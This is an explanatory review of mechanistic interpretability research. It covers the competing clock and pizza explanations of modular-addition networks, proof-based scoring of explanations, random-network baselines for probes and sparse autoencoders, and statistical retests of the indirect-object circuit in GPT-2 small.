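midpoint = cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

The direction of the midpoint gives half of the summed angle, or the opposite direction if the first factor is negative. Doubling the angle removes the ambiguity, since the extra half-turn becomes a full turn. The MLP block can approximately double an angle t using absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. Its neurons are ReLUs, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise, so two of them can compute an absolute value.

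On a clock face, the hours 10 and 3 sit at 300° and 90°. Their midpoint lies at 15°, about a quarter of the way from the centre to the rim, and doubling that angle gives 30°, which is one o'clock. The midpoint of 6 and 7 lies near the rim at 195°, and doubling gives 390°, which is also one o'clock. But 1 and 7 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre, and the same is true of 2 and 8. The algorithm therefore gives both pairs the same output, although 1 + 7 is 8 and 2 + 8 is 10.

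This weakness appears in the logits. For one frequency, the two algorithms predict:

- **Clock:** cos(w(a + b − c))
- **Pizza:** |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor is close to 0 when a and b are nearly opposite. A network can compensate by using several frequencies, because two numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. The constant-attention network had an accuracy of 32.8% when Zhong and colleagues reduced its embedding to one circle, and 91.4% when they reduced it to three. The network with standard attention reached 100% with three circles.

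### Measurements that separate the two algorithms

Zhong and colleagues used the differences between the formulas to classify networks automatically. Their first measure, gradient symmetricity, compares how a logit responds to small changes in the embeddings of a and b. The pizza uses only the sum of the embeddings, so the two responses are the same and the measure is 1. In the clock, the two responses generally differ.

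The second measure, distance irrelevance, is computed from the logit of the right answer for every pair. It divides the logit's average spread among pairs with the same difference a − b by its spread among all pairs. A low value means that the difference largely determines the logit, as the pizza formula predicts.

| Measure | Constant attention | Standard attention |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 0.994 | 0.334 |
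| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |

In further experiments, many networks were trained with the two kinds of attention mixed in varying proportions. Networks with mostly constant attention tended to learn the pizza, and those with mostly standard attention tended to learn the clock, with a fairly sharp change in between. Wider networks needed a higher proportion of standard attention to learn the clock, perhaps because their linear layers are more powerful. Some networks may use the clock at some frequencies and the pizza at others.

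The cutoffs in this classification are free parameters. Zhong and colleagues call a distance irrelevance of 0.4 the usual boundary, but draw the dividing line in their plots at 0.6. More importantly, their main results include only networks whose embeddings form clean circles, which were 34% of the one-layer transformers they trained and 6 to 12% of those with two to four layers. The two best-known explanations of modular addition therefore cover a minority of the networks they trained. Other networks arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left most of those algorithms for later work.

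### Rival explanations of networks that combine permutations

Modular addition is an example of a group, a set of operations in which doing one operation after another is equivalent to a single operation in the set. Shuffles of a deck of cards are another example. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) extended the rotation algorithm to groups in general. The proposed algorithm represents each operation as a matrix and multiplies the matrices, according to the summary in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025).

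In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024) proposed another mechanism for networks that combine shuffles. A coset is a family of related operations, for example all shuffles that move the top card to second place. If the first shuffle moves the top card to second place and the second shuffle moves the card in second place to third, the combined shuffle moves the top card to third. Enough facts of this kind identify the combined shuffle, so a network could use them to find it without multiplying whole matrices.

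Activations alone may not be enough to decide between these explanations. A shuffle can be written as a matrix in which one entry is 1 if the top card moves to second place and 0 otherwise. That entry also shows whether the shuffle belongs to the coset, so a neuron that tracks it fits both explanations. The explanations differ in what the network does next with that information.

McCracken and colleagues report that the coset circuits came from reverse-engineering networks trained under the same conditions as those of Chughtai and colleagues, and they think this refutes the general matrix algorithm. Their own theory uses a looser version of cosets, so they are not neutral judges. *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) studies the same networks. Its verification method can compare rival explanations by what each lets an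 analyst prove about the network.

### Scoring an explanation by the proof it allows

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) developed this method on a different task. Its small transformers read four numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. In the paper's explanation, the single attention head gives exponentially more weight to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to.

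To test an explanation, the analyst uses it to design a calculation that takes the network's weights and gives a lower bound on its accuracy. The analyst must prove that the bound holds for any weights. The analyst then scores the explanation on how much computation the proof needs and how close the bound is to the true accuracy.

With an empty explanation such as "the network somehow finds the largest number", one option is to run the network on all 16.8 million possible sequences, which gives the exact accuracy but saves no work. The other is to skip some of the work and assume the worst about everything left unexplained. Since nothing is explained, the network might be wrong on every sequence, so the only guarantee is an accuracy of at least 0, which is true of any network. A detailed but false explanation has a similar problem, because the calculation uses the real weights. If the head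 did not favour larger numbers, a proof that relied on it doing so would give a poor guarantee.

This is stricter than an ordinary ablation because the proof must hold even if the unexplained parts take their worst possible values. The table shows the trade-off, with guarantees averaged over 151 trained networks.

| What the proof uses | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation, all inputs tested | 2^47 | 0.999 |
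| The network's three separate pathways, each checked by brute force | 2^25 | 0.953 |
| More of the explanation of what the pathways do | 2^21 | 0.702 |
| No explanation, no inputs tested | almost none | 0 |

The second proof takes about four million times less computation than the first, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points weaker. The third is even shorter, but its guarantee is much weaker. Gross and colleagues attribute such losses to small leftover terms in the weights that no explanation covers. These terms mostly do little harm in practice, but a proof must cover the case where they all add up in the worst way.

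A weak guarantee therefore does not prove an explanation false, since the analyst may have bounded the errors loosely. Leaving out one step of the calculation cut the third guarantee from 0.702 to 0.349, with about the same amount of computation. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) nevertheless recommends the method because it can assess explanations from any source and favors those that are both accurate and simple.

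### Neurons that approximate an integral

Running a modular-addition network on every input takes almost no time with 59 or 113 numbers, so nobody needs a proof to learn how accurate it is. The proof is useful here only as a test of the explanation. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues point out in *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) that earlier work did poorly by this standard at one step. Nanda and colleagues and Zhong and colleagues had run the MLP block on all inputs to establish what it produces, but had not explained how its neurons produce it.

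Yip and colleagues studied networks with constant attention and found that the MLP block approximates an integral, the area under a curve. At the main frequency w of a group of neurons, the calculation is:

∫ ReLU[cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)] × cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) cos(w(a + b − c))

The integral runs over a full circle of angles φ. Each neuron samples the curve at a point set by its own angle and contributes one rectangle to the area. The right-hand side is the clock's logit, and the pizza's extra factor multiplies the whole expression. This explains how a row of simple neurons doubles an angle. Zhong and colleagues had confirmed the doubling only by measuring the output.

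The explanation also allows a short proof of an upper bound on the MLP block's error. The computation needed grows with the number of neurons plus the number of candidate answers, instead of with the number of input pairs. In the main network, the bound was between 48 and 70% of the size of the integral, depending on the frequency, while the actual error, measured by brute force, was 3 to 5%. Yip and colleagues count any bound below 100% as informative, but a naive calculation already gave 85% across their other networks, which is a fairer baseline. Because the proof covers only the MLP block, it does not guarantee a minimum accuracy for the whole network.

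They repeated the analysis on 151 training runs. In 100 of them, every neuron read and wrote at the same main frequency, as the explanation requires. Among the 358 frequencies in those networks, 82% had actual errors below 10%, and the typical guarantee for these was 40%. The integral is therefore common in networks of this kind but not universal.

Yip and colleagues also found that the logits of their supposed pizza networks fit the clock formula better, with 98% of the variance explained, against 86% for the pizza formula. They traced the difference to weaker waves at twice each main frequency. These waves add to the right answer's score when a and b are nearly opposite, which is where the pizza algorithm is weakest. When Yip and colleagues isolated the part of the MLP's output that comes from absolute values, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variance and the clock formula 85%. A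 network can thus combine its inputs as the pizza algorithm does and still produce clock-like logits, so the logits alone are an unreliable guide to the algorithm.

### One algorithm or two

Two papers from 2025 argue that modular-addition networks have more in common than the clock and pizza accounts suggest. They unify the two accounts at different levels. The papers come from overlapping groups, so neither is an independent check on the other.

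McCracken and colleagues describe a general scheme that both algorithms follow. It resembles the Chinese Remainder Theorem, under which certain sets of remainders identify a number uniquely. For instance, 10 is the only number below 91 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. A prime such as 59 has no smaller factors to use in this way, but each frequency can still narrow the answer to a set of numbers that lie close together on its circle, and the right answer is the number that belongs to all of these sets.

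They prove that the number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of p. For p = 59, their formula implies that with four randomly chosen frequencies, there is at least a 50% chance that the right answer leads every other answer by more than 10% of its own score. This agrees well with the results of Yip and colleagues, who found three to five main frequencies in most of their networks. In this account, the clock and the pizza are still two ways of carrying out one scheme. But the scheme is compatible with both because it doesn't specify how the network combines a and b, which was the original question.

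Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and argue that trained networks do not use the clock at all. They start from the finding that each neuron in the first layer receives approximately

cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ′)

where φ and φ′ are shifts that the neuron has learned. If the two shifts are equal for every neuron, the neurons' inputs at one frequency contain just two independent quantities, and these are the coordinates of the pizza's midpoint (times two). If the shifts differ, there are four quantities, and the points form a torus, the surface of a ring.

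A clock would instead place all pairs with the same sum at one point on the rim of a circle, and no pair near the centre. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues examined a network that Zhong and colleagues had presented as a clock. At the frequency they plotted, two quantities accounted for more than 99% of the variation in the neurons' inputs, and the points filled a disc, as expected for a pizza. Across hundreds of trained networks, neurons responded most strongly when a and b were close, and the pattern was nearly the same for standard and constant attention. Only networks that received the two embeddings side by side, rather than added together, formed a torus.

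Their theorem that the clock can't occur is weak evidence by itself, because it assumes that each neuron receives a term that depends on a plus one that depends on b, which already excludes the products a clock needs. The stronger evidence is that trained neurons fit this form. Nanda and colleagues had described neurons with formulas that do contain products, but they fitted the neurons' outputs, and a ReLU can create such products from a plain sum. This would reconcile the two descriptions of the neurons, but it doesn't explain why Nanda and colleagues also found products in two of their attention heads. Their training setup was different, so some networks may still multiply in the attention layer.

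If both kinds of network use the pizza, the measurements by Zhong and colleagues also need an explanation. The extra waves that Yip and colleagues found could make logits look clock-like, although Yip and colleagues studied these waves only with constant attention. Gradients could be unequal because small changes to an embedding also alter how much attention each number receives. This effect cannot occur with constant attention, and it might not show up in the neurons' inputs on ordinary pairs. The pizza seems to be more common than Zhong and colleagues thought, but the evidence against the clock is mainly the shape of the activations. A more direct test would be to replace each neuron's input in a standard-attention network with the best-fitting formula that has equal shifts, and see whether the network still gives the right answers.

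## Networks with random weights

A transformer that adds correctly must contain some mechanism for addition, so the dispute over the clock and the pizza was only about which one. An untrained network has no such mechanism, so researchers can run an interpretability method on a network with random weights to see what it returns when there is nothing to find. The best-known experiment of this kind is a neuroscience study of a fish.

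### The dead salmon

In 2009, Bennett, Baird and colleagues put a dead Atlantic salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it 48 photographs of people in social situations and asked it what emotion each person was feeling. The scanner recorded a signal from many small blocks of space, called voxels. For each voxel, a statistical test compared the signal during the photographs with the signal during rest. A voxel counted as active if noise alone would produce a difference that large less than once in a thousand tests (p < 0.001) and if it belonged to a group of at least three such voxels. *Neural Correlates of Interspecies Perspective Taking in the Post-Mortem Atlantic Salmon* reports an active cluster of 81 cubic millimetres in the salmon's brain cavity and a smaller one in its spinal column.

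The error came from running many tests without correcting for their number. A typical scan has about 130,000 voxels, so about 130 of them will pass a threshold of one in a thousand by chance. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. To keep the chance of any false positive below 5%, each voxel would have to reach p < 0.0000004. Bennett and colleagues used two less strict corrections and found no active voxels, even when they raised the tolerated error rate to 25%. All the major analysis programs already offered such corrections, but about a quarter of the comparable studies in NeuroImage in 2008 had not used one.

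Bennett and colleagues distinguish testing many voxels without a correction from a second error, in which researchers select voxels because they correlate strongly with some measure and then report the strength of that same correlation. Circuit researchers make the first error if they test hundreds of heads one by one without a correction, and the second if they score a circuit on the prompts they used to find it.

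### Film reviews in a random BERT

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* repeats the exercise on a version of BERT with random weights. The researchers gave it 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews and averaged its activations over each sentence. They split each layer's activations into principal components, the directions along which they vary most, and tested whether each component correlated with the review's positive or negative sentiment. Some components passed the usual threshold of p < 0.05. The researchers deliberately left out any correction to show what a careless analysis returns, and they expect a correction would remove these correlations.

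They also trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the label from the activations. The probe did better than chance on sentences it wasn't trained on, so correcting for multiple tests would probably not remove this result. A random network scrambles its input without erasing it, so a review that contains "terrible" produces different activations from one that contains "wonderful", and a probe can learn to tell them apart.

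The proposed remedy is to compare the trained network with random networks instead of with guessing. The analyst runs the same method on the trained network and on B randomised copies, then calculates:

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

Adding 1 to the numerator and denominator counts the trained network itself, which keeps the test valid for any B. With 100 random networks, p is below 0.05 only if at most four of them match the trained network. The table shows the researchers' results on three probing tasks, each tested with 100 random networks.

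| Task and network | Weights randomised | Trained network against guessing | Trained network against random networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews, BERT | All | Much better at every layer | Not significantly better at any layer |
| Parts of speech, BERT | All | Better | Significantly better only in the middle layers |
| Coordinates of places from their names, Pythia-160m | All except the embeddings | Much better | Clearly better by the final layers |

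At the usual significance threshold, the sentiment result means that at least five of the 100 random networks matched BERT at each layer. BERT may still have learned something about sentiment, because its lead over the random networks grew in the later layers, and averaging over a whole sentence may hide much of what those layers add.

A word's part of speech can often be identified from the word alone, because many words are nearly always nouns or nearly always verbs. For places, the probe explained about 45% of the variation in latitude and longitude from the embeddings alone, and 38% after the embeddings had passed through random layers. The trained layers improved on this only slightly. A researcher who compared the last layer with guessing would have credited the whole network with location information that was mostly present in the embeddings.

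### Creating a behaviour with a mask

A probe only reads activations. A circuit search that optimises a mask changes what the network computes, so it has more room to produce the behaviour under study. *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (2019) showed how far this can go. It introduced edge-popup, an algorithm that looks for useful subnetworks in a network whose random weights never change. *Ex uno plures* (2021) reviews the steps:

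1. Give every weight a score.
2. In each layer, keep the weights with the highest scores and set the others to zero.
3. Run the masked network and measure its error on the task.
4. Use gradient descent to adjust the scores, then return to step 2.

On the CIFAR-10 photographs, these subnetworks improved as the random networks grew wider and deeper, and eventually did as well as a full network with learned weights. The scores depend on the right answers, so the search is a form of training.

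A calculation shows why this works and how large the random network must be. Suppose a trained network would have a connection of strength 0.37, and the random network offers many parallel routes between the same two points, with strengths spread evenly between −1 and 1. The chance that a given route lies within 0.01 of 0.37 is 1%, so it takes about 460 routes to be 99% sure that at least one does. Adding the strengths of several routes together takes far fewer routes. Twenty routes have about a million subsets, and on average around 450 of those add up to within 0.001 of the target. Each further decimal place takes only three or four more routes. By this rough estimate, a random network tens of times larger than a trained one could contain a close copy of it.

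*Proving the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2020) turned this kind of argument into theorems. One shows that pruning neurons from a large enough two-layer network can approximate any other network with the same first-layer weights and bounded second-layer weights. Such proofs can require large networks. One supporting lemma bounds the error that random pruning causes in an average of k vectors, and the bound shrinks only as 1/√k, so halving it takes four times as many vectors.

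Shen, Yao and colleagues (2021) extended the experiments to machine translation in *What's Hidden in a One-layer Randomly Weighted Transformer?* They built each layer of a transformer by applying a different mask to the same layer of random weights. They scored the translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Translation benchmark | Random weights, masks only | With pretrained embeddings | Share of a trained transformer's score with those embeddings |
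|---|---|---|---|
| IWSLT14 | 29.45 | 34.14 | 98% |
| WMT14 | 17.29 | 25.24 | 92% |

Without the pretrained embeddings, the masked networks reached roughly 85% of the trained transformers' score on the first benchmark and roughly 63% on the second. The embeddings therefore account for much of the success on the second benchmark, but the masks alone still produced a working translator from random weights.

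These results are from 2019 to 2021, and the networks were small by current standards. A larger network contains more subnetworks that a mask could select, so the problem remains. It is more serious for masks over single weights than for masks over whole attention heads, which can only combine heads whose functions are already fixed.

*Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models* (2026) ran the corresponding check on two speech models, HuBERT and Wav2Vec 2.0. Its search optimises masks over weights and edges. Circuits from randomly initialised versions of the models did better than chance, but commonly about 10 percentage points worse than circuits from the pretrained models, and up to 25 points worse. The paper argues that circuits from the random models would have done equally well if the search merely built circuits out of noise.

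The gap between the pretrained and random models shows that pretraining matters, but how much it matters depends on the accuracy expected from guessing. If a task has two equally likely answers, and the pretrained model scores 90% and the random one 80%, then three-quarters of the gain over guessing was available without pretraining. The gap also does not show that the pretrained model already used the circuit. It would also appear if the search had built the circuit, because pretrained weights are better material for this than random ones. A more direct test is to change the selected weights in the intact network and see whether its behaviour changes as expected from the circuit.

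The same caution applies to other flexible searches. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites exhaustive searches that found many incompatible explanations even in small random networks. It also cites studies that fitted alignment maps to random networks. These maps match activations to the variables of a proposed algorithm.

### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

Single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts, so many researchers describe a network's activations in units other than neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rebuild the activations from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few at a time. Each dictionary entry is called a latent and ideally stands for one recognisable concept.

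Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained such autoencoders on the residual streams of Pythia models, a family of language models, with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. The dictionary had 64 times as many entries as the activations had dimensions, and 32 latents could be active at once. They compared five versions of each model:

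| Version | How it differs from the ordinary trained model |
|---|---|
| Trained | No difference |
| Randomised, embeddings included | Every weight matrix contains noise with the mean and variance of the trained one |
| Randomised, embeddings kept | The same, but the embedding and output matrices stay as trained |
| Step 0 | The weights are those from before training began |
| Control | The weights are as trained, but each occurrence of a token gets a fresh random vector |

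The language model Llama 3.1 70B then wrote an explanation for each of 100 latents per autoencoder, based on texts that activated them. To score an explanation, the same model read texts with certain tokens marked and judged which marks correctly showed where the latent was active. A good explanation should make these judgements accurate.

The randomised models' scores were far closer to the trained models' scores than to those of the control, which was expected to perform at chance. Standard measures of how well the autoencoders rebuilt the activations showed a broadly similar pattern. The results held across model sizes, and in smaller sets of models with ten times as much training data. The interpretability score was also a poor guide to how good the autoencoder was. On the one-billion-parameter model, very small dictionaries rebuilt the activations much less accurately but got similar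 scores.

Examining individual latents reveals a difference between random and trained models that the scores do not capture. In the untrained version of the largest model, one latent responded to the word "trainers" in texts about tennis coaches, medical simulators and running shoes. In a randomised version, another responded to "Stark" in Starkville, the company name Stark Raving Solutions and Tony Stark. Both latents responded to a particular piece of text regardless of its meaning. A latent in the trained model, by contrast, responded to several words in passages about economic development.

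Heap and colleagues measured this difference with entropy:

H = −Σ pₜ log pₜ

Here pₜ is the share of a latent's total activation that falls on token t in the texts that activate it most. With logarithms to base 2, a latent that responds to one token scores 0, and one that responds equally to eight tokens scores 3. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as expected if later layers represent more abstract ideas. In the randomised models, it was generally lower and did not rise in this way.

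The control had the highest entropy and the worst explanations, so high entropy alone is not a sign of learning. The trained model stood out because some of its latents responded to many different tokens and still had accurate explanations. In the randomised models, the more tokens a latent responded to, the worse its explanation tended to be. Heap and colleagues criticise average interpretability scores because they count a latent for one word as much as a latent for an idea. They do not claim that sparse autoencoders learn nothing from trained networks.

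Researchers can also randomize part of the autoencoder instead of the language model. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) set either the encoder, which reads the activations, or the decoder, which rebuilds them, to random values, froze it, and trained the rest. When a probe used five latents to detect a concept, these half-random autoencoders scored within 3 to 8% of fully trained ones. In another version, training could move the random directions only slightly, yet the autoencoder rebuilt activations about as well as some fully trained ones, and sometimes better. Learned directions therefore seem to contribute less to these scores than the method's popularity suggests.

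### What random networks keep from their inputs

A positive result on a random network can be correct. The latent for "trainers" would respond to the same word in new text, whereas a second scan of the salmon would probably have shown different active voxels, because the first ones were noise. A transformer with random embeddings still gives each token its own consistent vector, and the residual stream carries that vector to the last layer. An autoencoder that finds a latent for the token has therefore described the activations correctly. The control breaks this consistency, so Heap and colleagues expected its explanations to do no better than chance.

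They discuss two ways in which random layers could make activations easy to interpret. One is that language may already be in superposition, meaning that a vector stores more features than it has dimensions because only a few features are active at once. Suppose the input is x = Dz + noise, where z lists the few active features and D assigns a direction to each. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z + noise. This changes only the directions of the features, so an autoencoder can still look for them.

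Random layers may also create sparse structure. When Heap and colleagues passed artificial data through a random two-layer network, the outputs were fairly sparse even when the inputs were Gaussian noise. Word embeddings also became sparser in such a network. Heap and colleagues leave open which effect matters more in random transformers.

Whether the result is an error depends on the claim. A random network's activations can contain information about sentiment, but the network has not learned to compute sentiment. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats confusing these two claims as a separate problem from ordinary sampling error, because more data would only make the analyst more confident in the wrong claim.

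### How to run the check

The first decision is which weights to randomise, since each choice preserves something different.

| What to randomise | What stays the same | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| All weights | The architecture and the input text | Does the finding depend on training at all? |
| All weights except the embeddings | What the model learned about single tokens | Do the later layers add anything? |
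| One block of layers | The rest of the trained network | Does the finding depend on that block? |
| The orientation of one layer's activations, by a random rotation | Distances and angles between activations | Does the finding depend on individual neurons? |
| The labels | The whole network | Can the method fit arbitrary labels? |

A rotation is useless as a baseline for a linear probe, because the probe can learn the rotated direction. Another possible baseline is a partly trained version of the network, which can show when in training an effect appears. A random baseline could exaggerate the effect of learning if its weights are the wrong size. Heap and colleagues found that models randomised with matching means and variances resembled the trained models more than the step-0 models did, perhaps because training changes the overall size of the weights.

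The second decision is which statistic to compare. Faithfulness is a poor choice because its formula divides by the difference in performance between the intact and the fully ablated network. In a random network both perform at about chance, so the ratio can take almost any value. Measuring how closely a circuit matches the network's own output can also mislead, because an almost empty circuit will match a random network that gives nearly the same output for every prompt. Accuracy on the task itself, at the same circuit size and on held-out prompts, avoids both problems.

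The analyst has to rerun the whole search on every random network, including any choice of layer or threshold. If the analyst reports the best of twelve layers in the trained network, it should be compared with the best of twelve in each random network. This guards against the salmon error, since the search has as many chances to succeed on each random network as on the trained one. The analyst should report the size of the gap as well as the p-value, because a trained network can score higher than every random one by a trivial margin.

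Twenty random networks are enough to reach p < 0.05, but only if the trained network beats all of them (1/21 is about 0.048). This takes little compute for a probe and much more for a sparse autoencoder, which the analyst has to train afresh on each network. Circuits also pass this test easily, because random networks, unlike the trained one, usually can't do the task. To find out whether the chosen heads do better than other heads in the trained network, the analyst has to compare them with random circuits from that network.

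## The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traces how GPT-2 Small picks the right name to end a sentence, and describes a circuit of 26 attention heads that does this. Researchers have compared the circuit with random circuits and retested it in several other ways. It has since become a common test case for automatic circuit searches and for methods that look for variables along directions in activation space.

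### The task and the heads

GPT-2 small should complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". John is the subject of the second clause and Mary is the indirect object, so researchers call the task indirect object identification. Wang and colleagues generated such sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. They measured the logit of the right name minus the logit of the repeated one. Across 100,000 sentences, this difference averaged 3.56, and the right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

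A simple algorithm solves the task: find all the names, drop any that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. Wang and colleagues claim that the circuit implements this algorithm with seven classes of heads. One class is called S-Inhibition heads, where "S" stands for subject.

| Class | Heads | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the word after it |
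| Duplicate token heads | 3 | Signal at the second "John" that the name has occurred before, and where |
| Induction heads | 4 | Produce the same signal from what the previous token heads copied |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Bring the signal to the end of the sentence and steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover heads | 3 | Copy the remaining name, "Mary", to the output |
| Negative name mover heads | 2 | Lower the score of the name they read |
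| Backup name mover heads | 8 | Help to produce the name when the name movers are ablated |

Wang and colleagues found the heads by working backwards from the output. Using a method called path patching, they replaced one head's activation with its value on a sentence with three different names, and let the change travel only along a chosen route, such as directly to the logits. Replacing three of the heads lowered the logit difference most, and they labelled these the name movers. They then used the same procedure to find which earlier heads influenced the name movers, and so on towards the input.

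Part of the explanation makes numerical predictions. According to Wang and colleagues, the S-inhibition heads carry two signals, the name to avoid and its position. They gave these heads activations from altered sentences, in which the position signal was right or reversed and the name signal was right, unrelated or reversed. A short formula approximates the six resulting logit differences:

logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position + 0.99 × name

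The formula counts a correct signal as 1, an unrelated one as 0 and a reversed one as −1. When both signals are correct, it gives 3.30, and the measured value was 3.55. When both are reversed, it gives −3.30, and the measured value was −3.16, so the model rated "John" as more likely. The formula uses two fitted numbers to describe six measurements with an average error of about 0.3, which leaves much less room for overfitting than the choice of heads does.

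Wang and colleagues give the circuit's size as 1.1% of the model because they count each head separately at each token position. The circuit's 26 heads are 18% of the model's 144. They left every MLP block intact, and the model could no longer do the task when they ablated all the MLP blocks after the first.

### Heads that take over after ablation

Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers at once to check for other heads that did the same job. The logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads in the late layers had begun to write the correct name. Of the two negative heads, one now lowered that name's logit less, and the other began to raise it.

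They added eight of the replacement heads to the circuit as backup name movers. They acknowledge that the membership of this class is somewhat arbitrary. They kept heads with an effect above 2% that didn't already belong to another class, and only four of the eight behave much like the original name movers. They suggest that the model learned to compensate because it was trained with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network, but they did not test this.

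Backup heads make ablation results harder to interpret. The name movers account for much of the intact model's performance on the task, but an analyst who measured importance only by the damage from removing them would have put their joint contribution at 5%. The same analyst could also credit the backup heads with a role they hardly play until the name movers are removed.

### The original scores

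Wang and colleagues scored the circuit on three criteria. To measure faithfulness, they replaced every head outside the circuit with its average over sentences with three different names. The circuit's logit difference was 0.46 below the full model's, so it reached 87% of the model's performance. This percentage is measured from zero, whereas the usual formula measures from the performance of a fully ablated model.

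Completeness requires the circuit and the model to stay alike when both lose the same heads. For a set K of heads from the circuit, the incompleteness score is

|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

where F is the average logit difference, C the circuit and M the model. The 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues tested only some of them. They drew ten at random, removed each class in turn, and built ten more with a greedy search that added whichever head increased the score most.

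"Interpretability in the Wild" ran the same tests on a simpler circuit of 13 heads, which left out the negative heads, the backup heads and three others with less clear roles.

| Test | 26 heads | 13 heads |
|---|---|---|
| Gap to the full model's logit difference of 3.56 | 0.46 | 0.1 |
| Incompleteness, random sets and whole classes | Small | Much larger |
| Incompleteness, greedy search | Up to 3.09 | Similarly large |

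The smaller circuit comes closer to the model's score, so it is better on faithfulness alone. The larger circuit, which includes the heads that take over after ablation, does better in the tests that remove random sets of heads or whole classes. But the greedy search found sets whose removal made either circuit behave very differently from the model. A score of 3.09 is almost as large as the gap between the intact model and one that is guessing. These sets mixed heads from several classes, and Wang and colleagues could not explain most of them.

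The third criterion, minimality, requires that removing any head changes the result once some set of other heads has been removed. Wang and colleagues searched for such a set for each head, and every head passed, with an effect of at least 1% of the original logit difference. Removing other heads first is reasonable for backup heads, which matter only when others are missing. But the analyst may choose a different set for each head, which gives every head several chances to pass.

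### Changing how the ablation is done

The 87% score also depends on how the analyst ablates the other heads. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) lists six choices an analyst has to make.

| Choice | Wang and colleagues' evaluation | Alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Units of the description | Attention heads | Heads and MLP blocks, neurons, sparse features |
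| What to ablate | Whole heads | Single edges, or whole paths from input to output |
| Replacement value | Average | Zero, noise, or the value from another input |
| Token positions | Specific ones | All |
| Direction | Start from a normal sentence and remove information | Start from an altered sentence and restore information |
| Target | Everything outside the circuit | The circuit itself |

Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made all the same methodological choices. The options they list give 384 combinations, though not all are practical. When they varied the method on this circuit and several others, seemingly minor changes often altered the faithfulness score considerably.

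Wang and colleagues describe their circuit in terms of connections but test it by keeping whole heads, which also leaves connections outside the circuit active. Testing the circuit they describe requires ablating individual connections.

The replacement value also changes what the circuit has to do. An average over many sentences removes the particular names but keeps what the sentences have in common, such as the fact that a name comes next, so the circuit only has to choose between names. Zeros remove the shared information too. Wang and colleagues had tried zeros and found the results noisy.

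Miller and colleagues conclude that a faithfulness score reflects the analyst's choices as well as the circuit. They do not recommend a single correct method, but they ask researchers to state precisely what they claim. An analyst who tries several methods and reports the best score adds another free parameter to the search, even if the circuit never changes.

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., 2026) cites another retest, which a researcher posted as a comment on an online forum. The retest used causal scrubbing, a demanding method that treats every path through the network separately. The circuit recovered only a fraction of the original logit difference, though the researcher was unsure how to interpret the figures.

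### Hypothesis tests on six circuits

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) turned the informal criteria into statistical tests and applied them to six published circuits. Engineers had built two of these into a transformer by hand. The other four, from trained models, were the indirect-object circuit, the war-date circuit, an induction circuit that continues repeated text, and a circuit that completes docstrings, the descriptions programmers write inside their code.

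Three of the tests compare the circuit with an ideal:

- **Equivalence:** the circuit and the model should each score higher on about half the prompts.
- **Independence:** once the circuit is removed, the remaining network's score on a prompt should be unrelated to the intact model's score on it.
- **Minimality:** removing any edge of the circuit should matter more than removing an edge that was added at random.

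For the minimality test, Shi and colleagues add a random path to the circuit, remove one of the edges the path added and record how much the score changes. Repeating this shows how large a change to expect from an edge that does nothing useful. Because they test many edges, they apply the Bonferroni correction.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two built by hand | Pass | Pass | Pass |
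| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect object | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| War dates | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The tests' null hypothesis is that the circuit is ideal, so passing means only that there was no clear evidence of a flaw, and failing doesn't show how large the flaw is. The equivalence test rejects a circuit that does slightly worse than the model on every prompt, but could pass one with large errors in both directions.

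The failure on minimality is consistent with the result of Wang and colleagues, because a head can matter even if some of its connections do not. Wang and colleagues tested whole heads and could remove other heads before testing one, while Shi and colleagues tested single edges with the rest of the circuit in place. In two of the circuits from trained models, Shi and colleagues removed 20% of the edges with little effect on how well the circuit matched the model.

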